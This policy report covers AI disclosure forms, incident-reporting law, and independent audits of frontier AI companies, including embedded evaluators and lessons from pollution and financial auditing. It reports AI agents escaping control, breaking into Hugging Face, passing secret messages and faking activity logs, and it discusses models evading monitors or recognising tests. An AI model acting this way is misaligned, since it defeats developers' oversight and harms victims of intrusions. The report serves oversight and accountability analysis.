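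A similar gap appears in what smaller companies tell public buyers. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form that an American coalition of more than 600 public bodies asks vendors to complete. It has 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data trained it and how well it performs. The researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 to 3 on several topics and interviewed 19 people who write or read them.

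Vendors did best at describing what their product is for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, often because they used phrases such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms included no performance results, although 18 of those named or alluded to a way of measuring performance. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a public dataset.

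One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a chatbot for city residents answers 98% of simple questions correctly and 58% of complicated ones. If four-fifths of the questions in the vendor's test are simple, the chatbot scores 90%. In a city where half the questions are complicated, it would answer 78% correctly. The vendor's figure would be true, but a buyer could not use it to predict how the chatbot would perform for the city's residents.

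The coalition posts many of the forms in a searchable public registry, and vendors told the researchers they saw the forms as a chance to attract customers. The coalition mainly checks whether the forms are complete, not whether they are accurate. Some buyers didn't want more detail. One said she cared only about how a product solved the problem, not how it was programmed. The forms were more useful for starting a conversation, in which an official could ask what a vendor meant by "mandatory human review". One vendor answered more frankly because it trusted that the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. This frankness helps the agency, but a vendor may not be as frank in a registry that its competitors can read.

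The researchers worked closely with the coalition. They judged only the forms, so their findings don't show how good the products were. Still, the forms fail Fung and colleagues' test because buyers have them when choosing a product but can't use them to compare products' accuracy.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

Incident reporting differs from these disclosures because the company must report what went wrong and cannot choose a flattering subject. The first serious test of this duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face.

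Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems that week, but it did not yet know whose. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed the activity, but by the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had detected the intrusion and begun containing it.

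As far as is known, no law required either announcement. Californian law requires hacked companies to reveal certain breaches of personal data, but when Hugging Face published its announcement, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. New York's law uses the same definition of a reportable incident and was not yet in force. EU law also requires reports of serious incidents, but these are confidential, so the public would not have learned of the intrusion from one.

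Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the American definition. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth has three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
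- The way it did so demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had not set out to make them deceive the company. (KQED's report that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too strong.) They were less sure about the first, since the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and thought the third was the hardest to satisfy.

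More evidence on the first condition emerged in late August, when investigators whom OpenAI had given access reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This looks much like deception of the developer. The evidence does not settle the third condition, but the state official had given his view before it was public. Officials needed details from inside OpenAI to know whether it had to report, and a report is meant to supply those details.

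The public would have learned nothing at the time even from a mandatory report. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, a "short and plain" description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and nobody can obtain it through a public records request. OpenAI's voluntary statement was far more detailed than the law requires a report to be.

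OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly count on keeping its part secret. An incident that the victim has not publicised is a better test. Mission Local describes one from May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI's connection to it became public only months later, when Reuters reported it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own after OpenAI's announcement, but nobody outside the companies knows how many others there have been.

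### Making incident reports more useful

The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition by saying that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. An office that received thousands of trivial reports might well miss an important one, but the state is in little danger of that at present. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that no frontier company met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the law covered none of the summer's escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Even Ziosi and colleagues, who call SB 53 a critical first step, conclude that California still has to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

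Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, and of surprising events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They would also give officials the power to investigate and ask follow-up questions. The November report to California's governor likewise recommends wider incident reporting and giving the state authority to order an emergency shutdown, but all of these measures are still only recommendations.

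Wider reporting duties could discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments uncover, but the law does not specify how thorough they must be, the company has an incentive to assess less. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting a minimum standard for the assessments and allowing companies to file anonymous, combined reports, so that none is worse off for having searched carefully. SB 53 already takes a similar approach by requiring the Office of Emergency Services, from January 2027, to produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. Lawmakers may learn from this report how often models escape their developers' control, but a hospital choosing between two companies' models cannot use it to find out whose models escaped.

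## Independent audits of frontier AI companies

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to describe their own safety practices but does not require anyone to check what they say. Illinois will require an independent audit from 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Unlike audits of hiring software or credit models, these arrangements cover how a company behaves as well as what it has built.

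### From one model to the whole company

Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, points out that the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. A company's staff may use a model long before customers do, and during that time a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself or interfere with its successor's training. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

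The danger also depends on the company's procedures. Suppose staff give a model a million tasks a week, and it tries to switch off its monitoring in one of every 10,000. It will make 100 attempts a week. If monitoring software covers 90% of the tasks and detects 95% of the attempts in them, about 15 attempts a week go unnoticed. If it covers only half the tasks, more than 50 go unnoticed. Tests of the model alone would give the same result in both cases.

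Brundage and colleagues say an auditor makes an "abstraction error" when she examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor needs access to the model's internals to do this, along with staff interviews, records of the company's decisions, and figures on how it allocates its computing power, which could reveal a model the company has not shown the auditor.

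METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes an early attempt at a company-level assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from misaligned AI agents operating inside each company.

### Four levels of assurance

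An audit of a whole company can be thorough or superficial, and "independently audited" could describe either. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much the auditor had to take on trust.

At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time, relies heavily on information from the company, and draws conclusions mainly about that system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the best anyone had achieved and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues set this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At higher levels, the auditor makes still fewer assumptions. At level 4, where verification is continuous, she can rule out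 any deception by the company that would materially change her conclusions.

Suppose a company states that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An auditor at level 1 might run the monitoring software on examples that the company supplies and report how many dangerous actions it catches. At level 2 she might read the logs herself, interview the engineers and count how many agents the software covers, but she would still be trusting the company to give her complete logs. At level 3 she might compare the logs with independent records of computing use. To reach level 4 she would have to rule out that the company had doctored those records too, or was running agents in a data centre she did not know about.

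Brundage and colleagues judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and outline research to change that. Part of the technical difficulty is catching a company that falsifies its answers. Zero-knowledge proofs have so far worked only for networks far smaller than frontier models, and secure hardware is least convincing when the audited company owns the machines. Both methods also start from a model that the company has presented for audit. Organisationally, continuous audits at every leading company would need far more qualified auditors than exist, and Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of auditors among the most urgent needs.

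They also want each conclusion to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change, which may happen within days of an audit.

### What an Illinois audit will certify

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Act's main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, the same thresholds as SB 53. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a company must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls.

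The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The audit report states whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A company that skips the audit, or fails to publish it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

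The auditor certifies that the company has obeyed the law, not that its models are safe. Much of what the law requires is that the company follow its own safety framework. In the earlier example, companies A and B released equally dangerous models, but only company A broke its own framework. An Illinois auditor would report a deviation at company A and none at company B. If company A then raised its limit and published a justification, next year's report could show no deviation there either.

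Even so, the audit can reveal what public disclosure does not. An Illinois auditor could find out whether OpenAI had followed its framework internally, which the Midas Project could not do. The Act also requires the framework to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so the auditor has reason to look beyond the product customers see.

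How strict the auditor will be is harder to predict. If a framework promises monitoring of all internal agents and she finds that 97% are monitored, she might call that substantial compliance or ask what the other 3% were doing. Accountants have detailed standards for such judgements, but frontier AI auditors do not. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report. Researchers also haven't settled how to test the models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build. Frontier audits may end up like those of the DNA laboratories, which met a vaguely worded standard with little testing.

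The penalties are unlikely to worry companies of this size. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of $200 million a year, or 200 times the maximum penalty for a first missed audit. Companies may worry more about the auditor's findings, because the law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives companies a reason to fix faults before the auditor arrives, but also a reason to keep damaging facts out of the report. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential, in their audits.

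### California, Virginia and the White House accord

Illinois companies will need auditors by 2028, and other states have started to decide who should qualify. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California passed two laws on this in 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", which would check developers' compliance. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Stopping unqualified firms from selling clean reports is useful, but if the ban also covered unpaid researchers, it would be illegal for them to do a study like *Gender Shades* without registering.

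Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027. Neither Virginia's law nor California's two laws require a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

The federal government has asked for audits but has not required them. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord with four commitments and no dates. They agreed on deadlines in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to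 convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord's commitments are all voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. None of the dated commitments covers publishing the auditor's findings. Still, the accord may lead companies that had no outside auditor to hire one a year before Illinois would require it. It will probably change less at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already brought in outside evaluators and present them as part of how they meet their commitments.

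### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies gained support in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give them the kind of ongoing access employees have. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models' alignment during training. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal, which compares these evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to it immediately. Sam Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

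Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for independent evaluation. Anthropic wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators who see that information can publish reasoned conclusions about it, so outsiders need not rely only on the company's account.

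In October, METR became the first to get such access at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic also works with Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

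OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a particular task.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess risks across the company | Similar to an employee's | Reports that Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports that OpenAI can ask to redact |
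| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction and delay |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only |
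| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analyse models' internals to monitor and improve training | Models' internals | Some findings as the work progresses |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment for the work. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request, but Transluce will publicly report its requests and OpenAI's refusals. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

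Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the terms bar it from publishing its results on such models. This restriction conflicts with the main argument for putting evaluators inside companies. If Transluce found that an unreleased model often deceived OpenAI's staff, the finding would go to the board committee but not to the public.

Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the company had switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If it found no independent evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours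 and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to an independent audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging how safe they are.

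Both companies fall short of some outside recommendations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for "full editorial control" and strong protection against interference. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly, whereas Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's six-person team has four months. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but considers the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge.

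The short terms also mean that OpenAI never has to dismiss an evaluator, because it can choose not to renew the agreement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. At Anthropic, Amodei pledged ongoing access, but no law obliges the company to keep METR. Illinois will require Anthropic to hire an auditor in 2028, but the auditor need not be METR, and the Act does not require that anyone be given the access an employee has. The evaluators' best protection at present may be the attention a company would attract if it ended such an arrangement after a critical report.

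### What the evaluators have published

The four OpenAI projects are at an early stage. Transluce's staff start in early December, so their six weeks will end after the White House deadline for hiring auditors. Apollo's two reports are also still to come. The record so far is therefore mostly METR's work, which began before METR had employee-level access at any company.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, had very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and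 noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

In August METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the Hugging Face intrusion. In October it published a lighter review of another Anthropic risk report, based only on the report's internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but kept all their conclusions.

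The first results of METR's deeper access came on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

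The October review was published without redactions, although Anthropic could have blocked it, while the November assessment lost most of its best evidence. The difference in access helps explain this. Evaluators who have read one document have few secrets to reveal, but those with an employee's access will base their conclusions on the material that a company most wants to protect. Deeper access can therefore leave evaluators better informed without making the published report more informative.

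On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with what METR had seen. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows how much the choice of words mattered in Anthropic's public report in August, which stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that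 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers without the private version could not tell how close that estimate was to 2.

### Does access amount to oversight?

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security, 2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's work gives some reason to think it will. METR found a counting error, said that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and reported that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the possible missed threshold from the public report.

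Gyges said no in September, before Anthropic had announced the terms, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The critical findings since then are evidence against the suspicion that METR would be lenient with Anthropic, but they do not resolve the concern about authority. A bank cannot send its regulator's supervisors away, and the regulator can punish it. METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, but it cannot make Anthropic pause. The attorney general of Illinois has no audit duty to enforce until 2028.

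Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research might help competitors do the same, and a faster race could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Readers would have gained most from seeing evidence of that kind, and instead they have to trust METR's judgement.

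In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that readers should have to trust evaluators as little as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's safety practices, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. The argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards. If a company publishes how often its monitors miss a dangerous action, that mainly helps competitors improve their own monitors, although it may also help an attacker. Evidence about faster research is harder to publish because the useful details are what competitors want.

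Cotra also doubts that evaluators should concentrate on verifying what companies say. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, so evaluators should investigate the important questions themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing assessments based on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. A precise claim at least commits the company to something an evaluator could disprove.

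The OpenAI pilot will test four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. If Apollo Research finds none, that result will be only as strong as its evidence that an attempt would have left detectable traces. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that the team may explain publicly what limited its work.

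## Who pays the auditor and who checks the audit

New York's hiring law, the Digital Services Act and Illinois's frontier AI law all let a company choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who wants the same contract next year has a reason to be lenient, and a reputation for leniency may attract other clients too. The company can also shop around. Suppose the evidence about a flawed system is ambiguous, and each of four honest auditors would independently have a 30% chance of passing it. A company that picks one at random has a 30% chance of a clean report, but a company that sounds out all four and hires one who is willing to pass the system has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴).

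Auditors sometimes report against their clients, as FTI Consulting did against Pornhub. But outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained, so they cannot tell how often auditors hold back. Somebody has to repeat the auditors' measurements to find out, as a team of economists did in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to commission yearly audits. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the state pollution board. No audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about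 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010, working with the board. Of 473 factories around the state's two largest cities, they randomly chose 233 for new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

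- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

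Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules. For particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, auditors there had reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors were apparently inventing figures that would attract no attention.

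Across all pollutants, the new rules removed most of the false reporting.

| Share of readings within the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

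Factories also polluted less under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The improvement was in water pollution, with no significant change in air pollution. It came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were a closure warning or an order to cut off the factory's power, compared with under 10% when it was below one and a half times the limit. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty factories, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

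Doubling the government board's own inspections from two to four a year did not achieve the same result in a second trial. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report for the study's funder, presents preliminary findings that inspectors cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly.

The researchers introduced the audit reforms together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

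Gujarat later changed its scheme in response to the study, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require auditors to be assigned at random, but they leave fees to later guidelines, so factories may still pay their auditors directly.

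### What would work for AI

A flat fee from a central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Random assignment is harder because it needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and New York could probably find enough firms able to calculate impact ratios. Frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators, and they specialise. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for similar cases, such as an accountant learning a client's books.

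Checking an audit by repeating it requires an agreed way to measure the result. Two teams that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. A second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same table of applicants, and checking where the table came from would have exposed the random scores in one of New York's hiring audits. But no such method exists for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer. Two careful teams could disagree about that, and a bonus for matching the second team would then reward the first for agreeing with it, whether or not it was right.

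Another team can still re-check parts of a frontier audit by rerunning a sample of the tests or recounting the results. METR caught Anthropic's counting error in this way. Duflo and colleagues also cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could similarly give auditors a model with a hidden flaw planted in it. The regulator would have good reason to doubt an auditor who missed the planted flaw, though an auditor who found it might still miss a natural one.

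Penalties are the hardest part to copy. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the sampled factories that filed audits had their utilities cut off at least once. Regulators can act this firmly against AI companies. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. But that was a privacy case that did not arise from an audit, and Illinois's audit law relies on fines of at most $3 million per violation. Since Gujarat's factories mostly cleaned up where they risked severe sanctions, accurate AI audits might inform the public without changing companies' behavior much.

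### Enron and the credit rating agencies

A well-known auditor may risk its reputation for one client, despite the common argument that it would not. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, stopped auditing public companies the following year.

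The PCAOB, the oversight board Congress created in 2002, decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The same law restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client, but the client still pays for the audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, and Congress did not adopt the idea.

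Studies of the reform suggest that checking auditors helps even when their clients pay them. In 2011 Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors had left the market after the law passed. These auditors had done worse work on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from new auditors. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors that could be inspected warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

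Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling mortgage-backed securities paid agencies to rate those securities, and many with top ratings later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the payments influenced ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-minded team that issued them.

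A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general made issuers pay for ratings upfront, so an agency would earn something even if the issuer then chose a competitor. But issuers still chose and paid the agencies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Few auditors, and what they depend on

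In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent assessment of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The largest group was the British government's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Auditors of ordinary AI products are more numerous, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes their work as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

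Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for assessment organisations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many of these organisations are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in evaluation capacity may make this problem worse, because it would make Anthropic, whose own models need evaluating, one of the field's largest funders.

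An evaluator who takes no fee, such as Transluce at OpenAI, still depends on the company for access. If testing a model thoroughly would cost $300,000 at customer prices and the company waives the bill, it has in effect paid the evaluator $300,000, and it can stop doing so after a critical report. Early access to an unreleased model is worth even more, because nobody can buy it. Brundage and colleagues note that this dependence may implicitly pressure assessors to avoid findings that could lose them future access.

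Free access is less of a problem when the company cannot withdraw it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models should give external evaluators free access (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). But a developer that also chooses the evaluators can still replace one it dislikes. Developers may also decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, according to a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are leading developers.

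Some groups avoid this dependence by working mostly without official access. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood, an AI safety group, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Redwood can therefore criticise developers more freely, but it may have less inside evidence.

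Employment also ties auditors to AI companies. Kahn reports that these companies often make lucrative offers to the few people with the skills to audit them. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer may hesitate to embarrass a potential employer. Miles Brundage moved the other way, spending seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits but does not conduct them. His experience helps him know where auditors should look. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

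### Changing who pays and who chooses

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. Companies would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The fees need not be large. A 0.1% levy on combined company revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than the budget of Britain's institute.

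The weak point is that companies could choose whether to join. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about three in ten of the sampled factories filed no report in a given year, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty factories were among them. A voluntary scheme would probably miss the companies that most need an audit. The clearinghouse would also need protection from politicians, who might otherwise influence which auditors it assigns to which companies. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

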